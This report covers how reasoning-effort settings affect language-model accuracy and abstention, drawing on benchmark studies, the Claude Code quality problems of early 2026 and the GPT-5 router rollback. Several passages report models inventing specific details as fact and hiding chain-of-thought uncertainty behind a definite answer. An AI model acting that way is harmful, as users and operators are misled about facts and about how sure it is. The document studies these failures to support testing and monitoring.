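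## Testing on unfamiliar and unanswerable problems

A controller tuned on one kind of problem may choose badly on another, partly because a problem can look easier than it is. Suppose someone drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h. What is the average speed? The obvious answer is 45 km/h, the mean of the two speeds, but the trip covers 120 km in three hours, so the correct answer is 40 km/h. A router that has learned to associate short questions and small numbers with easy problems would send this one to fast mode. Reasoning models misjudge difficulty too. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that they tend to write disproportionately long chains of thought for simple problems and to reason too little about complex ones.

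The signal that should trigger slow mode is also learned. A router learns to score difficulty from labelled examples, and a confidence threshold depends on how training shaped the model's confidence, so neither will necessarily work the same way on new problems.

*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) gives an example from the shooting game Doom, in which a small, fast model chooses each move, such as attacking, collecting an item or heading for the exit, and a slower reasoning model can take over when needed. On 600 questions about game situations, with answers counted as right if they agreed with a rule-based program, the confidence of one fast model, Laya, separated right answers from wrong ones very well (AUROC 0.89). But Laya was right in 98% of fights, where its confidence was high, and in none of the situations where it should have headed for the exit, where its confidence was low. Within a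 single type of situation, its AUROC was 0.52, about the same as guessing.

A controller can still use such a signal while the types of situation stay the same, because it will hand over the ones Laya handles badly. The signal would be much less useful in a new kind of fight that Laya often lost, since Laya's confidence might well stay high. It weakened even when Bailo only shuffled the order of the answer options, with Laya's overall AUROC falling to 0.72.

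Thresholds calibrated on one dataset can also fail on another. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) tested a rule that either answers or abstains to meet a target error rate. After calibration on an easier dataset, the rule answered too often on a harder one, and for two models the error rate was several times the target. After calibration on the harder dataset, it abstained too often on the easier one. Recalibrating on 25 labelled questions from the new dataset brought the error rate back under control in every case, though the system then answered fewer questions. Dong and colleagues' early-exit rules also often exceeded their cap on losses when the task changed.

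### Three tests

"Unfamiliar" covers at least three situations, and a system that handles one of them may fail on another.

A new-subject test uses problems from a field that wasn't used to train or tune the model or its controller, such as science questions for a model that learned brief reasoning on maths. The tester should include both easy and hard problems, so that always choosing one mode isn't a good strategy. The questions should keep the same form where possible, because Lei and colleagues found that form alone changes how much a model reasons. Newly written or simulated problems are best, since the model can't have memorised the answers.

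A changed-condition test alters one detail of a familiar problem so that the usual answer becomes wrong. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, the tester could write that the bat costs $1, instead of $1 more than the ball. The ball then costs ten cents, and a model that repeats the well-known answer of five cents is wrong. The tester should keep both versions and make them nearly identical in length and wording, so that a controller relying on surface features will treat them alike. The tester can add a third version with an irrelevant change, such as different names or shuffled options, to check whether any rewording disrupts the system.

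A no-answer test removes a fact that the problem needs, or adds a false one. For example, a hall has 18 rows, and 37 of its seats are broken. How many people can sit down? Nobody can answer this without knowing the number of seats per row. Each of these questions needs to be paired with an answerable one, because otherwise a model that declined every question would get a perfect score.

In all three tests, the tester should run every problem in fast mode, in slow mode and with the controller choosing, then record the mode chosen, the accuracy, the stated confidence and any abstention. Running both modes separates a bad choice by the controller from a problem that neither mode can solve. These results would be warning signs:

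| Test | Mode chosen | Accuracy and confidence | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subject | Fast mode as often as before, though slow mode now does much better | Accuracy falls but confidence doesn't | Rare, even where both modes usually fail |
| Changed condition | Fast mode for both versions, though the changed one needs slow mode | Right on the original, confidently wrong on the changed version | Declining the changed version, though it has an answer |
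| No answer | Slow mode until the tokens run out | Any confident answer | As common on the answerable partner as on the question with no answer |

Any answer to an unanswerable question is wrong, even if the calculation behind it is good, so the tester should count its stated confidence as overconfidence. Recording whether the model invented the missing fact also helps. A model that assumes 20 seats per row and labels this as an assumption does far less harm than one that presents 323 seats as the answer.

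### Short reasoning on new subjects

In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence that brief reasoning can carry over to new subjects. They trained models on about 40,000 maths problems and recorded the shortest correct solution so far for each one. A correct solution earns 1 point if it is at most 10% longer than that record and 0.5 if it is longer, while a wrong one earns nothing. The length target therefore tightens only after the model has solved the problem more briefly.

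They then tested two DeepSeek models on other subjects without further training. The science test was GPQA Diamond, and the general-knowledge test was MMLU, which covers many academic subjects:

| Model and test | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, science | 16.0% → 25.4% | 8,514 → 3,259 |
| 1.5B, general knowledge | 38.8% → 44.2% | 1,680 → 622 |
| 1.5B, programming | 12.8% → 13.7% | 6,218 → 4,626 |
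| 7B, science | 35.2% → 47.2% | 7,289 → 2,871 |
| 7B, general knowledge | 63.9% → 65.1% | 1,171 → 449 |
| 7B, programming | 19.2% → 20.7% | 6,509 → 4,538 |

On GPQA's science questions, which have four options each, guessing gets 25% right, so the 1.5B model only rose from below chance to about chance. The original model's 16% suggests that many of its responses contained no usable answer, perhaps because they reached the length limit. The 7B model's rise is stronger evidence, but as in MetaCtrl's test, the original scored well below Min and colleagues' 49.0%, so part of the gain may be recovered accuracy. Even so, both models kept their accuracy on subjects outside their training while using far fewer tokens.

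Bian and colleagues also counted words such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively" in the 1.5B model's maths reasoning. These words became 78.8% less frequent, while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. A model can evidently lose most of its visible hesitation and backtracking without becoming less accurate overall, though average accuracy doesn't show whether some useful corrections were lost too.

Other methods have also transferred well. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) reports the highest accuracy on GPQA among the methods it compared, with responses 51.0% shorter. But a method that does well on one new subject may do poorly on another. In Bian and colleagues' comparison, a rival method called LC-R1 raised both models' science scores but lowered both programming scores by about three points.

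On some subjects, long reasoning can itself lead to wrong answers. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) studied theory-of-mind tasks, in which a model has to work out what other people know or believe. Models failed more often when they reasoned for longer, and did best with moderate reasoning that adapted to the task. Limiting the thinking tokens reduced the failures, so length seems to have been part of the cause and not just a sign that the questions were hard. Models also tended to start from one of the answer options and work backwards to justify it.

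### When high effort helps one model and not another

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CaveBench*, built physics problems that models are unlikely to have practised. Each one shows images from inside a simulated apparatus, and the model must work out what someone did to it from outside. In one, a pendulum, a balloon and a ball move about in the cabin of a vehicle, and the model has to infer when the vehicle sped up, braked or turned. An answer counts only if it is right about all six steps. On 200 problems, effort had opposite effects on two models:

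| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.5%, 520 tokens | 67.0%, 1,266 tokens | 74.0%, 3,330 tokens |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5%, 1,841 tokens | 21.5%, 5,345 tokens | 8.0%, 5,870 tokens |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the benefit of high effort depends on how well a model uses the extra deliberation, but their token limits may be another explanation. Gemini could write at most 6,144 tokens in its first response, and at high effort it wrote 5,870 on average, so many responses were probably cut off. They allowed a short follow-up when a response had no usable answer, but this raised the number of correct answers only from 12 to 16. Both models improved from low to medium effort, where Gemini had more room within the limit.

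The result still helps someone choosing settings, because a customer who combined high effort with a tight token limit would get the same bad answers. Testers should record how often each mode reaches its token limit. Otherwise they may mistake unfinished answers for overthinking.

The effect of higher effort also varied with the type of apparatus. It raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 4 to 10 out of 10 on one set of pendulum problems, but lowered it from 7 to 5 on an optical apparatus. The loss of two problems could easily be chance, but the pendulum gain is too large to dismiss. Someone tuning a controller only on the optical problems would have had no reason to make it choose high effort for the pendulums.

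### Unanswerable questions after shortening

The most direct evidence on abstention comes from Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*. They compared 21 shortened models with their originals on FaithEval, a test in which each question comes with a text that doesn't contain the answer. Truthfulness is the share of questions for which the model acknowledges this. Here is a selection of the results:

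| Original model | Shortening method | Truthfulness | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | L1 | 51.0% → 34.6% | 1,125 → 395 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | "Be concise" prompt | 51.0% → 48.8% | 1,125 → 1,032 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | Thinkless | 53.2% → 36.4% | 487 → 691 |
| DeepSeek 7B | L1 | 60.2% → 56.4% | 373 → 362 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Preference training | 60.2% → 63.4% | 373 → 231 |
| Qwen3-8B | L1 | 75.8% → 79.0% | 523 → 373 |
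| DeepSeek 8B | Merging with another model | 68.4% → 71.4% | 398 → 95 |
| QwQ 32B | O1-Pruner | 67.4% → 73.0% | 497 → 383 |

L1 uses reinforcement learning to control how long a model reasons, and O1-Pruner trains a model to write shorter chains of thought.

Truthfulness rose in 11 of the 21 comparisons and fell in 10, so shortening has no consistent effect. The large losses were all in 1.5B models, where Thinkless and two versions of L1 each lost 14 to 17 points. No shortened version of a larger model lost more than four. Every score is a multiple of 0.2 points, which fits a test of 500 questions. On a test that size, chance could well explain a change of three points but not one of 16.

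Model size probably matters, but these results can't show how much. With L1, the 1.5B model lost 16.4 points, the 7B model lost 3.8 and the 8B model gained 3.2, which seems to support an effect of size. But the original models also differed in their earlier training, and L1 shortened their output by very different amounts (65%, 3% and 29%, respectively). The 7B and 8B models are almost the same size, yet their results went in opposite directions. Only one comparison used a 32B model, and nobody ran Thinkless on anything larger than 1.5B.

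Output length explains even less of the change in scores. On these questions, Thinkless wrote more than its original model but still lost 16.8 points, while the merged 8B model wrote 76% less and gained three points.

What the training rewarded may matter more. Fang and colleagues' reward for Thinkless gives credit only for correct answers, not for declining, so a small model could learn to always give an answer. Zeng and colleagues' own method, the preference training in the table, instead used examples of general conversation in which the shorter of two responses was also the better one. It left Qwen3-8B's truthfulness almost unchanged, at 75.0%, and raised that of two other models. Zeng and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that shortening may partly overwrite habits from earlier safety training. They didn't test either idea, and their preference training differed from the other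 methods in both data and algorithm.

The study included no answerable questions of the same kind, so a rise in truthfulness could mean that a model had become more willing to decline any question. It also didn't record the models' stated confidence, so we don't know how sure the 1.5B models were of the answers they made up.

Doing well on unanswerable questions is weak evidence that a model is cautious in other ways. The L1 version of Qwen3-8B gained 3.2 points on truthfulness, but its safety score on a test of harmful requests fell from 68.8% to 58.8%.

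### Does more reasoning help a model abstain?

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) pairs each unanswerable question with an answerable one, using 1,404 matched pairs of physics questions about simulated videos. In some pairs, the second video hides the outcome behind a wall or stops too early to show it. In others, the video stays the same but the question becomes impossible to answer, such as "What is the weight of the red color?"

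Their score combines three rates:

score = accuracy × max(0, correct abstention − false abstention)

Accuracy and false abstention are measured on the answerable questions, and correct abstention on the unanswerable ones. If a model answers 80% of answerable questions correctly, wrongly declines 10% of them and correctly declines 60% of the unanswerable ones, it scores 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.40. A model that always declines or never declines scores zero.

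Thinking helped Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined 34% of the unanswerable questions with thinking off and 49% with it on. Its score rose from 0.199 to 0.292. Thinking hurt Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, whose ordinary version declined 38% and scored 0.246, while its thinking version declined 29% and scored 0.180. GPT-5 declined 12% with no reasoning and about 10% at medium and high effort. In all these settings, the models wrongly declined fewer than 2% of the answerable questions.

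Lowering Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning budget left its abstention rate at 30%, but may have led to more fabrication in its wrong answers. Pramono and colleagues checked about 100 failures at each budget for fabricated premises, meaning claims about things the video didn't show. For example, another Gemini model described an object hitting a wall and rebounding, and gave times for these events, though none of this was visible. The share of failures with a fabricated premise rose from 87% at the normal budget to 96% at the lower one. However, the model that labelled the failures was given both the reasoning and the answer at the normal budget, but only the answer at the lower one, so the increase is only weak evidence that less reasoning leads to more fabrication.

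In 17% to 24% of the failures by thinking models, the chain of thought expressed uncertainty but the model still gave a definite answer, so someone who read only the answer would not see that uncertainty.

Changing the prompt made much more difference than changing the reasoning budget. With an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention rate at the lower budget rose from 30% to 86%, and wrongly declined questions rose from 1.5% to 4.9%. With the same instruction, the smaller Gemma 4 E4B abstained too often, declining 26% of the questions it could have answered. Testers should therefore try each mode with and without permission to abstain, and check the answerable counterparts of the unanswerable questions both times.

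Coding agents behave in a similar way. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini reports of bugs that didn't exist, so the right response was to change nothing. The model correctly left the code unchanged in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at extra-high effort, but the difference was not statistically significant. Changing the prompt had a larger effect here too.

Brief reasoning may even help. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that rewarding models for efficient reasoning made them better at abstaining on questions that leave out something a solver needs. It also tested people, who generally spent no longer on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. That makes sense for questions like the one about the hall, where a solver only has to notice that a number is missing and more calculation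 won't supply it. A controller that treats every doubtful question as a hard one will send these to slow mode and waste computation on them, so it would do better with abstention as a third option.

### The missing experiment

A literature search found no study that varied reasoning mode, unfamiliarity and stated confidence together. It also found no test, under changed conditions, of a model that chooses its own mode. The search was too brief to rule out such studies. Pramono and colleagues come closest, using matched pairs and several reasoning settings, but they measured abstention rather than stated confidence.

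The evidence that cutting self-correction leads to confident errors on unfamiliar problems comes from separate studies, which used different models and problems. Min and colleagues showed, mostly on maths problems, that early exits lose corrections. Yoon and colleagues showed that cutting exploration and backtracking can raise confidence without raising accuracy on factual questions. Dong and colleagues and *Pause and Reflect* showed that thresholds can fail when the task changes. Zeng and colleagues showed that, after training for shorter reasoning, some small models respond less often that a question has no answer. None of these studies shows the whole sequence in one system, and Bian and colleagues showed that heavily shortened reasoning can still perform well on new subjects. The risk is plausible enough to test for, but a developer shouldn't assume that every fast mode has it.

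A developer could run the missing experiment on a single model with a set of familiar problems and a changed version of each. Here are some invented results, with accuracy first and average stated confidence second:

| Mode | Familiar problems | Changed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 92%, 93% | 84%, 88% |
| Fast | 90%, 92% | 60%, 90% |

On familiar problems, fast mode is overconfident by two points and slow mode by one, so the choice of mode hardly matters. On changed problems, fast mode is overconfident by 30 points and slow mode by four. The gap between the modes grows from one point to 26, as the assembled argument predicts. If slow mode were also overconfident by 30 points there, the cause would be the unfamiliarity, and switching to slow mode wouldn't fix it.

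Even the results in the table wouldn't prove that lost self-correction caused the errors, because fast mode also leaves out ordinary working. To check, the developer could read the slow-mode traces for the changed problems that fast mode got confidently wrong. If many traces reach the same wrong answer and then correct it, lost self-correction is a likely cause. If they are right from the first attempt, fast mode more likely failed because it skipped the working.

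## Setting defaults and monitoring a model in use

Tests before release can't cover everything people will ask of a model. Whoever runs it has to pick a default effort level, which most users will never change, and watch for errors the tests missed. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is an example of how this can go wrong. Between February and April 2026, Anthropic changed how much the agent reasoned and how much of its earlier reasoning it kept, and some users reported that its work had become worse.

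### The changes to Claude Code

In February, Claude Opus 4.6 began deciding how long to reason on each turn instead of using a fixed token budget. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News that this tended to work better than fixed budgets. The default effort level was high, and at that level the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

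On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to medium. In its internal tests, the model was slightly less capable at medium effort than at high, but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a message in the program, and users could switch back. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. It reversed the change on April 7 and later called the lower default "the wrong tradeoff".

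The test results and the complaints could both be accurate. Suppose medium effort does just as well on the 90% of tasks that are routine, but succeeds 20 percentage points less often on the 10% that are hard. The average success rate falls by only two points, which a tester could fairly call slight. A programmer who works mostly on hard problems would see a drop of close to 20 points.

The second change was meant to save money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has access to its reasons for earlier edits. From March 26, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete old reasoning once. A bug made it delete reasoning again on every later turn, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even reasoning from the current turn was lost. The agent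 became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

This failure differs from reasoning too briefly, because the model could still reason at length on each turn but couldn't check new work against the reasoning behind its earlier work.

On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy, and added a length limit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every session. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic later found that scores on one evaluation fell by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and it removed the limit on April 20.

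The limit applied to the text that users see, and Anthropic doesn't explain why it hurt the quality of the code. The agent may have been using its remarks between tool calls to reason through the task. Lei and colleagues found that models often reason in their visible text when thinking is turned off.

### Why internal tests missed the problems

Anthropic's tests detected the loss at medium effort, but the company misjudged how much it would matter. The tests did not detect the other two problems.

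The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When it later had Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

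The length limit passed several weeks of testing because the evaluations were too narrow. Anthropic found the drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. It doesn't report how many tasks the evaluation contained, which matters for a difference this small. On 500 tasks with 80% accuracy, two separate runs of the same system would typically differ by about 2.5 points by chance. A tester who runs enough evaluations will also find a drop in one of them by chance. But both models fell by the same amount, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

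User complaints were also hard to interpret. Each change affected different people at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

### Invented details on turns without reasoning

Some users suspected that the model was thinking less. One had analysed stored sessions and concluded that its thinking had become about 67% shallower by late February. Cherny replied that Claude Code had stopped showing the reasoning to users, which also kept it out of the sessions stored on their computers. Someone analysing those files could therefore mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning.

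A few hours later, Cherny reported on five transcripts that a user had submitted. On some turns the model had invented details: a version number for the payment company Stripe's software interface, the end of a code that identifies a saved change, and a list of software packages. The medium default hadn't caused these errors, because Anthropic's records showed that every request had gone out at high effort. The records also showed no reasoning on the turns with invented details, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking had allotted too little reasoning to the turns with errors, and suggested a setting that forces a fixed reasoning budget.

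This closely matches the failure the research gives reason to fear, and it happened in a widely used product. Even at the high effort setting, the model skipped its reasoning and stated a specific, false detail as fact.

Five transcripts from someone with a complaint can't show how often a model fabricates information when it skips reasoning. Cherny didn't report how many turns without reasoning were correct. If a session had 80 such turns and three contained fabrications, the error rate would be under 4%, and the other 77 turns would have saved time without introducing errors.

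The match between missing reasoning and invented details doesn't establish a cause either. Programmers look up all three of these details, and reasoning can't produce a version number that the model hasn't learned. Reasoning might still have helped by leading the model to check them. The deletion bug may also have affected these sessions, if they took place after March 26.

One user who tried the suggested setting reported a huge improvement. Another got results as poor as before. The model made a long run of self-corrections before reaching the right answer, and in one session it again invented an answer without researching it. Anthropic's later account of the quality problems doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so Cherny's explanation remains a hypothesis.

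### What became of the GPT-5 router

OpenAI had tried a different kind of automatic choice in August 2025, when GPT-5 came to ChatGPT with a router that sent each question to either a reasoning or a non-reasoning model. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the question, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard". It also learned from users' behaviour.

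OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the router failed on launch day. OpenAI had meant to retire the menu for choosing a model, but Samaa TV reported that it was back within days, with Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. OpenAI told customers that it had fixed the routing. Anand Chowdhary, cofounder of a company that sells AI software, told Fortune (2025) that bad routing "feels broken".

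On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed the router that automatically switched between fast and reasoning models for people on its free and cheapest paid plans. Their default became the fast GPT-5.2 Instant, and they had to select Thinking themselves. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the router had raised use of reasoning models among free users from under 1% to 7% in four months, but fewer people used ChatGPT each day, apparently because they disliked waiting. Subscribers on the more expensive plans kept the router.

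The drop in use shows what people were willing to wait for, not whether the answers were right. Someone who gets a confident wrong answer in two seconds may be satisfied with it. A router that learns from users' behaviour, or a company that judges one by daily use, will tend to undervalue corrections that users never see. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught people that slower answers can be better. That might help a little, but most Claude Code users kept the default even after several notices, even though they are mostly programmers.

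OpenAI has since moved towards a single model with adjustable effort. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol began giving both instant and slower answers to Plus and Pro subscribers, who set the amount of thought with a slider (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Free users got the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna and a "Think" button. In an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common with Sol than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with Luna. OpenAI didn't break these figures down by effort, so they don't show how many more errors the models make on the quick setting.

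### Current defaults

Developers who build on these models choose the effort level in each request, or get the default if they leave it out. Anthropic's *Effort* guide and the equivalent guides from OpenAI and Google give the following settings for some recent models:

| Model | Default effort | Can developers turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | No |
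| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | Only the reasoning before the first step, at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | Yes, at high effort or below |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | No |
| GPT-6 Luna | Medium | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | No |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Minimal | Not completely |

In all three companies' models, the effort level sets how much the model tends to reason, and the model adjusts that amount to the question. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget".

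Even where developers can't turn reasoning off, the model may skip it on some steps. Osmani (2026), in *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code*, tells users that Opus 5.5 thinks before every reply. Anthropic's *Effort* guide says that a step that only processes a tool's result can skip thinking at any effort level. An agent may take many such steps before it replies, and it could invent a detail at any of them.

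The same guide warns that at low effort Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, stop early or skip a check in long agent prompts. Low effort may therefore remove useful steps as well as padding.

A default can also change when a customer upgrades. Customers who had never set an effort level went from high to medium when they moved from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and the same happened between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The new model can still perform as well at the lower level, because companies train the levels separately for each model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* reports that Opus 5.5 at medium matched or beat Opus 5 at high on coding and office work. But customers who don't notice the change won't test its effects, so setting the level explicitly is safer.

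### Watching how the model reasons

An operator should log the number of reasoning tokens on every turn, along with the model version, effort level, prompt version and whether the reply reached its token limit. OpenAI and Google report reasoning token counts with each response. For Claude, Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests counting how many responses contain a thinking block. The log should use these records rather than the text on the screen, since hidden text made the 67% estimate unreliable. With a router, a sudden fall in the share of questions sent to slow mode would reveal within hours a fault like the one on GPT-5's launch day.

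The log should also record how much earlier reasoning the model can still use. Claude Code's deletion bug might not have changed the length of reasoning on each turn, but in every session that had been idle for an hour, a count of retained reasoning blocks would have fallen to one. OpenAI's service already provides part of this information by indicating in each response whether reasoning from earlier turns was available. GPT-5.6 models use that reasoning by default and earlier models don't, so upgrading or switching models can change which reasoning is available to the agent.

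The next step is to audit a random sample of turns with no reasoning, because complaints reveal only the errors that users notice. As with counting repairs, the operator needs a sample of about 300 to be fairly sure of catching an error that occurs on 1% of turns. Software can do part of the audit by checking whether a package, version number or saved change exists. The operator also needs permission to read people's sessions. An audit like this could have found the invented details in Cherny's five transcripts before a customer did.

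The remedy for each error found depends on what went wrong. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* recommends higher effort if the model skipped a file, didn't run the tests or gave up partway through. It recommends a more capable model if the current one had all the information, clearly tried and still failed. An invented version number may need a different remedy, such as an instruction to look up every version before using it.

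The operator should also compare errors and confidence between modes, but a direct comparison is misleading because the model tends to skip reasoning on easy turns. Suppose an audit covers 1,000 turns. The model gets 24 of the 400 turns without reasoning wrong (6%) and 60 of the 600 with reasoning wrong (10%), which makes skipping look safer. The operator then reruns the 400 turns with reasoning forced on, which corrects 18 of the 24 errors but introduces two new ones. That leaves eight errors (2%), so skipping had tripled the error rate on those turns.

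Some of these differences will be due to chance, as Sun and colleagues found when they compared effort levels, so the operator should run both modes several times. The operator should also ask for the model's confidence in each answer, using a separate request so that the answer isn't affected. They can then check whether confidence was low on the 18 errors that reasoning corrected. This comparison would have answered two questions the five transcripts left open: how often skipped reasoning causes an error, and whether there is any warning.

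### Changing a default

Before changing a default, an operator should test the new setting on hard and unusual tasks and report those results separately from the average. Anthropic and OpenAI both sensibly advise customers to test on representative tasks, but a representative sample contains few unusual ones, where a loss of self-correction is most likely to show. A separate set of difficult programming tasks might have revealed the problem with Anthropic's medium default, and broader tests did eventually reveal the problem with the length limit. For an agent, the tests should also cover unusual ways of working, such as resuming a session left idle for two hours, which would have triggered the deletion bug.

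Developers should run the same tests after any prompt edit that affects length. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on every model for each change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers have.

Gradual release catches problems that tests miss. The operator gives the change to perhaps 5% of users, chosen at random, and compares them with everyone else for long enough to include rare situations. If several changes are under way, each needs its own randomly chosen group. With gradual release, Anthropic could have seen which of its overlapping changes caused which complaints, and only a small share of users would have had the medium default. OpenAI could have found the router's fault without exposing all its customers to it. The operator should decide in advance what results will stop the release. These should include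 the error rate from audits, because speed and daily use can improve while answers get worse. Anthropic has said it will use gradual release and a waiting period for any change that might make the model less capable.

Finally, users need a way to override the default and a clear sign of which mode they are in. One Claude Code user, replying to Cherny, hadn't known about the move to medium effort until the quality of the work collapsed, and lost about a day fixing it. A label on each response might have prevented that. The return of ChatGPT's menu let people bypass a router that had misjudged their questions.

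An override protects only the people who use it, and fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users were using reasoning models before the router began choosing for them. An override can also fail to work as labeled. The user whose transcripts Cherny read had already chosen high effort, but the model still skipped reasoning on the turns that went wrong. An operator who offers a "think harder" setting should check the logs to confirm that the model reasons on every turn where a user would expect it to.
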